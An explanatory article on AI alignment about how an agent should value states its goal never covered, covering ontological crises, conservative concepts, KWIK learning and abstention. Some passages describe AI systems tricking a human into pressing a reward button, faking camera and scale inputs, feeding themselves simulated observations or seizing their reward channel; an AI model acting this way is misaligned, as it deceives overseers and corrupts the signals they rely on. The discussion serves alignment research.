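# Pessimism toward states a goal's definition never covered

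## States about which a goal says nothing

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Whoever writes the goal has certain situations, or states, in mind, but a capable agent may reach others. A state is covered if the author meant the goal's definition to apply to it. Otherwise it is uncovered, whether the definition gives it no value or an arbitrary one. One policy, pessimism toward uncovered states, is to give each of them a low value, called the floor value, instead of guessing how good or bad it is. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and draws on decision theory, the theory of rational choice.

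### What an agent needs in order to compare plans

A state is a description of the world at one moment, in the terms the agent uses. The agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. A plan is a choice of actions, which may depend on how events turn out. A utility function gives each state (or each whole history of states) a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, usually uses a reward instead, which is a number the agent receives at every step. The agent adds up the rewards, using a discount factor between 0 and 1 to shrink the later ones. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now.

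Actions have uncertain results, so the agent weights each value by its probability:

expected value of a plan = sum over states of (probability of the state under the plan × utility of the state)

The standard advice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Calculating this requires a value for every state the act might lead to. Suppose a plan leads with probability 0.95 to a state worth 12 and with probability 0.05 to a state without a value. The first state contributes 11.4, but the second state's contribution is undefined, so the plan's expected utility is undefined too, however small the second probability. Decision theorists allow for such gaps. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* represents an agent's desires by a "possibly partial" utility function. The gaps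 become a problem when an agent with a partial function has to choose.

### The diamond maximizer

*Diamond maximizer*, an article from Arbital, a former online encyclopedia of AI alignment, sets the task of writing a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given a computer too large to physically exist. The goal looks easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The article deliberately uses a simple goal because readers might otherwise blame every difficulty in specifying goals on the complexity of human values.

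The companion article *Ontology identification* gives an example in which the programmers knew atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Their agent represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four others of type 6. The agent then receives evidence for nuclei and quantum fields. A model built from those contains no type-6 objects, so the utility function has nothing to count. Common sense suggests that the agent should carry on and interpret "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons". *Ontology identification* calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it.

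If an agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms, the simplest hypothesis that fits the quantum experiments is that a vast computer, itself made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

Assigning the same utility to every quark-built universe does not help. No action is then better than another in those universes, so the agent behaves as if they had probability zero. This equivalence holds because no action changes whether the world consists of quarks. The floor value is also a constant, so the same reasoning applies to it when the agent cannot affect whether it ends up in a state the goal doesn't cover. When the agent's plan does determine this, a low constant makes it avoid such states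 and a high one makes it seek them.

Rebinding also settles questions that physics leaves open, such as whether carbon-14 counts toward the goal. Carbon-14 forms the same kind of bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Arbital's full definition allows any number of neutrons, but nobody ignorant of neutrons could have written that clause. A realistic agent would probably meet the problem long before it discovered new physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

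### Ontological crises and partial goals

Peter de Blanc (2011) gave this problem its general name, an ontological crisis, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The crisis occurs when an agent upgrades or replaces its ontology, and its original goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. The agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan. One solution is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever theory of the world it holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the environment, and the agent may learn to manipulate a reward signal that is only a proxy for those changes.

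Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) gives a more everyday example. A robot collects spare change around a house, using a world model of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so when it receives particles it throws an error and the robot crashes.

A goal's definition can also have gaps without any change of ontology. Dai's *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* (2019) describes the "partial utility function problem". Even in the everyday terms in which people hold their values, the function that best describes those values returns "I don't know" for some states, such as a world with an unimaginably large number of people. It is then unclear how to compute an expected utility that includes such a state. Dai adds that this simplifies the real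 problem, since the function might also return "essentially random extrapolated values" outside the region where it makes sense.

The random values are the more dangerous kind of gap because nothing in the arithmetic reveals them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a robot's reward for grass and dirt paths and never thinks of lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless label, which leads to an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive in, whereas Dai's robot stopped.

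### De Blanc's repair

De Blanc proposes translating the agent's utilities from its old ontology into its new one. The agent looks for a map that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and then values the new state at the average of the old utilities under that distribution. A second map takes old states to distributions over new ones. The agent adjusts both maps until each model can stand in for the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the result of an action with the old model, and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models' predictions of sensor readings should match as closely as possible too. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

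In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The corridor turns out to have five positions. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a best map from the new corridor to the old one that sends each end to the matching end and splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal gives 1 to the right end and 0 elsewhere, as intended.

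The method is appealing because it always returns a value, but this is also a weakness. If the old goal had assigned 0 and 1 to the two inner positions, the new middle position would have received 0.496, a number that reflects the structure of the two corridors and not anyone's judgment about the middle. The new utilities are also weighted averages of the old ones, so none can fall below the lowest old utility, even if the new ontology contains something worse than anything the goal's author thought of.

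De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. The paper closes by suggesting a single model with utilities for only some of its states. The agent would face Dai's problem again in the other states, and would guess their utilities by generalizing from the ones it has.

Some translations need less guesswork. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which, if two agents have learned models of the same environment, one agent's internal concepts are guaranteed to be functions of the other's. The theorems still apply when the conditions are slightly violated. If "diamond" met these conditions, an agent could translate the concept into its new physics without inventing a value. The theorems don't establish what to do with a concept that fails the conditions.

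### Silent goals, bad predictions and rare states

Writers on unfamiliar situations often fail to distinguish three conditions: the goal assigns no proper value to a state, the agent predicts badly there, or the state is rare in the agent's data. Any of these can hold without the others.

A goal can fail to cover a state even when the state is familiar and the agent predicts it well. Dai's robot is in the same house it has always searched for coins, and its new physics is more accurate than the old, but its utility function isn't defined in the new physics. A diamond the size of a moon is only rare. No agent has seen one, but its atoms count toward the goal like any others, and ordinary physics describes it well. A robot that handles slippery cubes every day and has the goal of getting one into a box has only a prediction problem. It can't tell where the next cube will land, but its goal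 ranks every landing place.

Experiments with learning systems support the separation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. In the coin test, the designers' reward covered the moved coin, so the gap lay in what the agent had learned. In the gem test, training had left open whether colour or shape mattered. Better prediction would not close either gap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a biased reward model may do more harm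 when its model of the world improves, because it pursues the wrong goal more competently.

Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane with full confidence but have low confidence on familiar, ambiguous pictures. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector that looks for unusual internal features scored 0.537 at identifying the dogs as new, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent that relied on such a detector to find uncovered states would miss many of them.

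The remedies differ as well. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's expected error into a part that clarifying the request would remove, a part that a better model would remove, and a remainder that the model can avoid only by abstaining. The paper tests these measures on intact and damaged versions of 1,000 questions. With one small language model, the clarification measure identified the damaged versions with a score of 0.78 on the same scale, against 0.52 for the model-error measure and 0.54 for the remainder. Its lead was smaller on naturally ambiguous questions, at 0.66 against 0.54 and 0.51. The split concerns what a questioner meant and does not account for rarity, so it only partly matches the three conditions. It does support treating an unclear request as a separate problem and resolving it by asking.

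### Five ways to fill the gap

A candidate reading of a goal extends it to uncovered states in a way that agrees with everything known about the goal. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, describes a simple case in *Research projects* (2021). An agent fixed to one spot uses a laser to move black cubes and earns reward for moving them to the bottom right of its field of view. Then it becomes able to walk. It could return to its old spot and carry on as before, or it could turn its head so that a cube slides down and to the right in its view. Each action follows from a reading of the goal that fits every reward the agent has received.

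An agent with several readings of its goal can treat the most probable one as true, or average over them, weighting each by its probability. It can also ignore them and assign the state a neutral zero or the floor value. Or it can decline to assign a number, and either refuse any plan that might reach the state or ask someone.

Suppose the agent has three plans. Plan A is worth 10 for certain. Plan B is worth 12 if it goes as intended but has a 5% chance of ending in a state the goal doesn't cover. Plan C is certain to end in that state. The state is worth 100, 0 or −200 under three candidate readings of the goal, which have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The agent takes the lowest value, −200, as its floor.

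| Rule | Value of the uncovered state | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reading | 100 | 10 | 16.4 | 100 | C |
| Average over readings | 60 | 10 | 14.4 | 60 | C |
| Neutral zero | 0 | 10 | 11.4 | 0 | B |
| Floor value | −200 | 10 | 1.4 | −200 | A |
| Refuse or ask | none | 10 | none | none | A, or a question |

An agent that trusts the most probable reading would choose C even if its value under the worst reading were minus a million. An agent that averages the readings does respond to the bad case, but it would give up C only if the value under the worst reading fell below −680. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a paper on robot motion planning, uses the average and notes that this amounts to planning with the mean reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that the mean throws away the uncertainty. A state worth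 60 under every reading has the same average as the one in the example.

The average also depends heavily on the weights. *Inverse Reward Design* treats readings that would have led to similar behaviour in training as equally likely. If each of the three readings has a weight of one third, the uncovered state averages −33.3, plan B's value drops to 9.7, and the averaging agent picks plan A instead.

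Assigning zero to uncovered states isn't neutral, because its effect depends on where the scale happens to begin. Subtracting 20 from every covered value doesn't change what the goal prefers among covered states, but it brings plans A and B to −10 and −7.6, so plan C, still at zero, now comes out highest.

The floor keeps the agent out of the uncovered state, but on the stated weights the agent forgoes an 80% chance of 100 and rejects plan B over a 5% risk. Any floor below −28 would have switched the choice from B to A, so the result does not depend on the exact value. Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, places similar rules on a continuum from the minimum of an agent's evaluations through their mean to their maximum. He adds that the minimum rule needs an acceptable default, such as doing nothing, for when every option looks bad. Plan A is that default in the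 example. If all three plans were certain to lead to uncovered states, each would score −200 and the floor would give no reason to prefer any of them.

Zero, the floor and refusal also require a boundary between covered and uncovered states. One way to draw it is with a conservative concept, a simple rule that fits the known positive examples and admits as few other cases as possible.

Asking can recover much of the value lost to the floor. If the agent learns the right reading before it acts, it takes C, B or A accordingly, and its expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 11.4 + 0.1 × 10 = 82.14, minus any value lost by asking. Without the answer, an averaging agent expects 60 and a pessimistic one settles for 10. *Ontology identification* likewise favors querying the programmers over optimizing a mixture of readings, especially where the readings call for different strategies. But the agent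 must still be able to identify the programmers, which it may be unable to do if its goal identifies them as things made of carbon atoms and its new physics contains only quantum fields.

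## Drawing a narrow boundary around what the goal covers

People who define a goal can rarely write down the boundary between the states it covers and those it doesn't. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that the agent instead learn a conservative concept from examples.

### Four rules that fit the same answers

In Yudkowsky's example, someone has a set of numbers in mind and answers seven questions about it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to the set, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these answers.

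| Rule | Numbers it accepts besides 3, 5, 13 and 19 |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9^999 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11 and 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | None |

An ordinary learner prefers the simplest rule, so it accepts 9^999, which shares little with the known members except being odd. The last rule is the narrowest, but it is only a list, so an agent using it could never produce anything new. A conservative concept lies between these extremes. Yudkowsky gives no formula for trading simplicity against narrowness, so the choice between the second and third rules remains open.

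Penalizing false positives (cases that the rule accepts but shouldn't) doesn't achieve the same thing, because the dangerous ones are among the cases that nobody has labelled. A comment on the Arbital page suggests counting false positives about 100 times as heavily as false negatives and adding a penalty for complexity. But "all odd numbers" makes no errors on the seven answers, so the heavier penalty doesn't affect it, and the complexity penalty then selects it. Yudkowsky replies in the same discussion that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. In that case, the learner lacks the information to work out what people meant and has to stay very close to the known positives.

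### Burritos and screwdrivers

The burrito problem is to get an advanced AI system to make a burrito that is safe to eat and doesn't merely look like one. The programmers show it five burritos and five other objects. If none of the other objects contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't need to mention it. Adding a burrito with botulinum to the negative examples may not teach the system to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A narrow rule stays close to the positive examples. Since none of the five burritos is poisonous, such a rule may exclude poisons that the programmers never thought of. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five in its exact arrangement of molecules.

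*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes the same problem using detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule for telling them apart may accept an extremely tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to make. The narrowest rule accepts only the scanned screwdrivers, which the system can't copy to the precision of the scans. One existing technique trains one network to make objects and another to tell them from real examples. This may be too strict, because the system could never satisfy the second network without the exact shades of paint on the originals. The paper suggests defining the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. It leaves open whether concepts that are neither the simplest nor the smallest form a natural kind.

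A goal covers the failures its author considered as well as the successes. When the goal is a burrito, an empty plate is covered, because the author had empty plates in mind and ranks them below burritos. To learn which states are covered, an agent needs examples of both the failures and the successes. An agent with only a concept of a burrito would treat an empty plate the same as a state the author never considered.

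### A boundary around causes

Two burritos can look identical to a camera even if one contains poison. A narrow boundary around the images would include both, so Yudkowsky wants the agent to draw the boundary around its model of what caused the images.

Taylor and colleagues consider a system that has to put food in a room. It learns the goal from a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button when there is food. In state A, there is a sandwich in the room. In state B, the system has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button, so the immediate observations are the same as in A. Taylor and colleagues suggest describing each state by a few features that predict future observations, and valuing a state by how close its features are to those of a known good state. The features of A and B would then differ, because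 moving the camera in B would reveal the printed picture.

This fails in state C, where the system has plugged its inputs into a simulation of A, so that all its future observations match A's. A possible remedy is to look at the past as well. Just before it entered the simulation, the system could perhaps still have seen the empty table, so the features of that earlier state would be far from A's. If features can change only slowly, C must be far from A too. For example, if the earlier state is at distance 10 from A and the features move at most 1 per step, C is at least 9 away from A. Taylor and colleagues suggest this as a research direction but don't work out a method.

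A boundary around causes also depends on the agent's ontology. An agent that switches from modeling the world as atoms to modeling it as quantum fields has to translate the boundary along with the goal.

### Conservative planning

The same idea applies to methods. Other things being equal, a conservative planner prefers steps like those in plans people have already approved. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines to assemble one, because the usual method seems less likely to produce a poisonous burrito. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI watches human players run around in a game and then has to get a box to the end of a room. Even if the AI gains the ability to fly, a conservative plan would keep it on the ground, like the players it watched.

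Conservative concepts and conservative planning work better together than separately. One early proposal for alignment was to train an AI on smiling faces. With a simple concept of a smile, the AI might turn all matter within reach into molecular smiley faces. A conservative concept might accept only smiles on human heads that are experiencing pleasure, but the AI could still build living heads with nanotechnology. A conservative planner would avoid that, though it might give people heroin, which already causes smiles. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that conservatism brings the result closer to the intended goal. If every conservative plan is much worse in other ways, the AI could flag the unusual step in a less conservative plan and ask a user to check it.

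Arbital also warns that a powerful optimizer may find a dangerous case within the conservative region. A possible defence is to count a case as unusual if it is the only case in that region with some special property that the optimizer seeks. This is hard to define because every event in the AI's plan has at least one special property, which is that the AI planned it.

### The smallest concept that contains the examples

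Learning theory makes part of the proposal precise. Here a concept is a set of cases, and the learner considers a fixed class of concepts. The class is closed under intersection if the overlap of any concepts in it is also in it. Axis-aligned boxes, which limit each measurement to a range, are one such class. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes the closure algorithm, which ignores the negative examples and returns the smallest concept that contains all the positive ones.

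Suppose the true concept is in the class and every label is right. The true concept then contains all the positive examples. The smallest concept is the intersection of all the concepts that contain them, including the true one, so it lies inside the true concept and never accepts a case that the true concept excludes. This guarantee holds for any number of examples, even one, and for new cases from any source, including situations unlike any in the training data.

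The number of cases the learner wrongly rejects does depend on both. *Lecture 1*, from a Tel Aviv University course, uses the example of people of medium build, whose weight and height each fall within a certain range. The learner draws the tightest rectangle around the people with positive labels. It errs only on people who fall outside that rectangle but inside the true one.

The same method works for a box in d dimensions, which has 2d faces. Let e be the learner's maximum acceptable error rate, and delta the chance of exceeding it.

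1. Along the inside of each face of the true box, mark off a strip that is just thick enough for a random case to fall in it with probability e/2d. (If the whole box is less probable than that, the error is already below e.)
2. If every strip contains at least one example, the learned box reaches into every strip. All its errors then lie in the strips, whose total probability is at most 2d × e/2d = e.
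3. The chance that all m examples miss a particular strip is (1 − e/2d)^m, which is at most exp(−em/2d).
4. With 2d strips, the chance that the examples miss at least one is at most 2d × exp(−em/2d).

This last quantity is no more than delta if

m ≥ (2d/e) ln(2d/delta)

With e and delta both at 0.05, two measurements need 351 examples and 20 need 5,348, about 15 times as many. More refined proofs remove the factor that grows with the logarithm of d. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the closure algorithm achieves the best possible error bound, up to a constant factor, for every intersection-closed class.

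The bound holds only if new cases come from the same source as the examples. If they come from elsewhere, the box may reject nearly all the good ones, but it still accepts no bad ones.

### When the assumptions fail

The true concept may lie outside the class. Suppose medium build really means a body mass index between 20 and 25, where the index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Someone 1.60 m tall who weighs 60 kg has an index of 23.4, and so does someone 1.85 m tall who weighs 80 kg. The smallest rectangle that contains both also contains someone 1.60 m tall who weighs 80 kg, with an index of about 31. More positive examples can't fix this, because they can only enlarge the rectangle.

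Leaving out a measurement has a similar effect. If the learner measures the toxin in each burrito and finds none in any positive example, its box allows no toxin and excludes every poisoned burrito. If it doesn't measure the toxin, no box can separate a poisoned burrito from an otherwise identical safe one. The burrito proposal can therefore work without any poisoned examples, but only if the agent's ontology represents the poison. Adding measurements as a precaution increases the number of examples the learner needs.

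A single wrong label can also make the box too large. If someone labels a burrito with 5 micrograms of toxin as safe, the box expands to accept any amount up to 5 micrograms. If each of 351 examples has an independent 1% chance of being a negative case labeled positive, the chance of at least one such error is 97%. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, give the example of a weak student who passes because the exam happened to cover the few topics the student studied. Their methods for noisy labels apply to linear classifiers and require limits on the noise and a well-behaved distribution of cases.

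The closure algorithm ignores negative labels, so wrong ones do no harm. This is useful when a learner's past predictions come back to it as labels, the setting *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) studies. If the learner has never accepted a false positive, only its negative predictions can be wrong. The paper proves a substantially better limit on the closure algorithm's mistakes when the class is closed under intersection or a suitable transformation makes it so.

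Some classes have no smallest concept. One example is the class of half-planes, each of which accepts everything on one side of a straight line. The overlap of two half-planes is usually a wedge, which is not a half-plane. Whichever half-plane the learner chooses, another may fit the examples equally well and exclude some cases that the first accepts. Sharma and Sun cite a theorem by Natarajan that gives two conditions for learning a class without false positives: every set of examples must have a smallest consistent concept, and the class must have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of a class's flexibility, is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

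Sharma and Sun mainly study how people respond to a classifier, which helps explain why false positives matter so much for an agent that acts. For example, a school publishes its admission rule, and rejected students try to change, perhaps by studying, until the rule accepts them. If the rule wrongly accepts even one kind of student, every student who can become that kind may do so. An agent that searches for states its goal accepts will find false positives in much the same way. A false negative does no harm in this model if the student can reach another point that the rule accepts, though in practice a boundary that is too narrow can rule out useful plans.

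### Whether conservatism is just ambiguity detection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that conservative concepts need separate work. In a comment on the burrito problem, Christiano (2016) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the programmers hope the system will extend the concept of a burrito to new objects as they intended, and Christiano feels "hopeless" about that. In the second, a burrito is whatever some real evaluation process would accept given enough time, and the only worry is that the system will make mistakes. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a capable learner can use it to earn a high reward, so the programmers don't need to build in conservatism. Christiano relates the remaining problem to identifying ambiguous inductions, where the data fit several rules that classify a new case differently. Another commenter on Arbital expects machine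 learning researchers to reduce the whole proposal to identifying ambiguous inductions.

Yudkowsky replied that generalizing conservatively from sample burritos seems much simpler than defining an ideal judge, which would have to recognize every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He added that the system might seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, or use a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the system. If it checks 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each check as the system uses to make a burrito, and this increases the total resources used by only half. But he didn't think that simply asking the judge to evaluate the burrito would work, and said the biggest open problem for this approach was finding a strategy that would.

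The closure algorithm partly supports Christiano. Under its assumptions, the smallest concept accepts exactly the cases that every concept consistent with the examples accepts, which are the unambiguously positive ones. But which cases are ambiguous depends on the class of possible rules. If the class contains every set of numbers, the only unambiguous members in Yudkowsky's example are 3, 5, 13 and 19. If it contains only ranges of odd numbers, 17 is an unambiguous member too. Ambiguity detection takes this class as given, whereas Yudkowsky's simplicity requirement is an attempt to choose it.

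### "Knows what it knows" learning

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set a precise standard for detecting ambiguity, which they call KWIK. For each case, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", after which it observes the right answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of failure must be small. The number of "I don't know" answers must also have a limit, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

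With a finite list of possible rules and no noise, the learner can keep every rule that fits what it has seen. If the remaining rules agree on a new case, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it answers "I don't know", observes the truth and discards the rules that were wrong. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so with k rules the learner gives that answer at most k − 1 times. In the paper's example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One customer starts a fight whenever present, unless another particular customer is there to keep the peace. With ten customers there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs to answer "I don't know" at most 89 times, while memorizing the outcome for every possible group could take 1,024 such answers.

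In another example, an agent repeatedly crosses a network and tries to find the cheapest path. It first takes a path that costs 13. A plausible guess from the costs it has seen puts the other paths at 14, so an agent that relies on this guess never discovers that one of them costs 12. A KWIK agent works out which costs follow from its observations. The cost of one part of the cheapest path doesn't, so the agent provisionally assumes that this cost is zero and tries the path. Li, Littman and Walsh thus use the boundary of the agent's knowledge to encourage exploration. A pessimistic agent could use the same boundary but assume a high cost, and would never find the better path.

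Avoiding all mistakes can require asking for the right answer many times. Suppose that a case is positive only if it has every property in some unknown subset of n yes-or-no properties. A learner that answers "no" whenever it is uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner, which avoids mistakes by answering "I don't know" when uncertain, may have to do so on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 properties, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need about a million requests for the answer. The first learner uses a conservative concept, since all its mistakes are false negatives. Conservatism is easier than full ambiguity detection because a conservative learner has to be certain only when it accepts a case, while a KWIK learner must also be certain when it rejects one. The comparison assumes that both learners observe the right answer afterwards,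 which may not happen if an agent avoids the states it rejects.

KWIK's accuracy guarantee also requires the true rule to be on the list. *Reliable prediction* (2016) describes a learner that consults 100 experts and answers only when all those with good records agree. If none of the experts is reliable on a new kind of question, they may all agree on a wrong answer. Taylor and colleagues point out that without this requirement, a version of KWIK may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

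An answer can also be partly informative. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that predict a set of possible outcomes. A prediction is correct if it includes what happens and nothing that the true rule forbids. For a parked car, the set could include staying still and moving off, but not accelerating faster than the engine allows. Depending on the class of rules, the best learner's mistakes over N cases stay below a fixed number, grow roughly as √N, or grow in proportion to N.

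### Abstaining on arbitrary cases

KWIK forbids even rare mistakes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a small error rate and still lets an adversary choose the new cases. It uses a selective classifier, which applies a rule to one set of cases and abstains on all others. An adversary who finds a single error can repeat it endlessly, so the classifier receives the whole batch of new cases, without labels, before determining where to abstain.

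Suppose the true concept is an interval on a line. If there are positive examples, the classifier can abstain in the gaps between them and the nearest negative examples and make no errors. If all the examples are negative, the interval must lie in one of the gaps between them. The classifier can then abstain in every gap that contains more than k new cases, answer "no" elsewhere, and make at most k errors. A dense cluster of new cases can therefore be a reason to abstain even if each case looks normal on its own.

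Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to other classes with an algorithm called Rejectron. It first trains a rule on the labelled examples, then looks for a second rule from the class that agrees with the first on those examples but often disagrees with it on the new cases. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search. The second rule is like a candidate reading of a goal, since the known data don't distinguish it from the first.

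With n examples and a class of VC dimension d, Rejectron's error rate on new cases and its abstention rate on familiar ones both shrink roughly as √(d/n). When new cases come from the same source as the examples, ordinary learning has an error rate of about d/n. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates are 1% and 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable when the new cases are arbitrary. They also cannot put a fixed limit on how often Rejectron abstains on new cases, because those may have nothing in common with the examples. Still, novelty detectors without such guarantees can fail badly. Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a variant of Rejectron on handwriting, with lower-case letters as examples and a mixture of lower-case and capital letters as new cases. It was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and those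 it rejected were mostly capitals.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compare abstaining on individual cases with accepting or rejecting a whole batch. They prove that an efficient method for the batch task, which looks easier, yields an efficient method for the individual task, if neither method assumes anything about the source of the examples. Known hardness results for the individual task therefore apply to the batch task, even for half-spaces, which generalize half-planes to any number of dimensions. An efficient method does exist for half-spaces if the learner can choose cases and request their labels before it sees the new batch.

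An agent in the world usually has to decide one case at a time. Recent work models this with a sequence of T cases, some from a fixed source of normal cases and the rest from an adversary. The labels the learner sees are all correct, but it never finds out which cases came from the adversary. It is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only on normal cases. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, suggest that an abstention could trigger a conservative default policy or a human review.

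Knowing what normal cases look like helps a learner a great deal. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for learners with this knowledge. When the VC dimension is 1, the method makes at most 48 mistakes in a million cases and, in expectation, at most two needless abstentions. A lower bound by Yu and Blanchard covers learners without this knowledge. For some class with the same VC dimension, any such learner faces an adversary against which it must expect at least 48 mistakes or at least 325 needless abstentions.

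Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, explain the gap with an adversary that divides the sequence into about √T blocks. Each block looks like a sample from a different source, and the learner can't tell which one contains the normal cases. Each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of being needless, and each prediction has at least a similar chance of being wrong. Over T cases, the expected total of mistakes and needless abstentions is therefore at least on the order of √T. Yu and Blanchard found the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension d, and its total grows roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT), which they prove is the best possible growth when the adversary must choose its cases in advance.

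## Setting the value of states outside the boundary

An agent with a boundary around the covered states also needs a floor value for the states outside it. This value is usually described as the lowest plausible one, which can mean three different numbers.

### What "lowest plausible value" can mean

Pessimism can mean giving an uncovered state the lowest value that any candidate reading of the goal assigns to it. This rule produced the floor of −200 in the example of plans A, B and C. Evidence that rules out the worst reading raises the floor. The floor can also exceed the value of a safe plan. If the readings value the state at 100, 40 and 15, the floor is 15, and an agent whose safe plan is worth 10 will head for the uncovered state. This is reasonable if the correct reading is among the candidates, because all of them favor going there. If the correct reading is missing, the floor offers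 no protection. Comparing values across readings also requires a common scale, which needs a shared reference point.

The phrase can instead mean the bottom of the known range, the lowest value that any covered state could have. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule in an algorithm that learns from a fixed record of past experience. Wherever the algorithm can't guarantee that its predictions are accurate, it sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent never leaves and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. Real rewards lie between −R and R, and the paper's main theorem sets κ to R. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, HALT is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, the lowest total that any course of action could earn. The algorithm looks for bad predictions rather than gaps in the goal, but a floor works the same way in both cases. The paper assumes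 that no real reward is below −R, which makes HALT at least as bad as anything it replaces, but nobody can assume this about a state the goal's author never considered.

Finally, the floor can be a penalty of arbitrary size. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the κ in MOReL as "an arbitrarily large negative reward". Such a penalty serves only to keep the agent away and doesn't estimate how bad the state is, so it should be judged by its effect on the agent's choices.

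If utility has no lower bound, the first two rules may yield no number. Suppose that for every whole number k, some candidate reading values the state at −k. Then for any floor the agent picks, some reading assigns a lower value. (If the values approach a limit without reaching it, the limit can serve as the floor.) The agent could set the floor at minus infinity, but then every plan with any chance of reaching an uncovered state has an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent can't compare those plans.

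*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) illustrates this problem with the example of planning an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, so if death has an infinite cost, all routes have the same infinite expected cost. The paper proposes choosing the plans most likely to reach the goal, and using the cost of the successful attempts only to break ties. A pessimistic agent with an infinitely low floor could similarly minimize its probability of reaching an uncovered state and consult its goal only to break ties. It would then give up any gain, however large, to avoid a one-in-a-billion increase in that probability.

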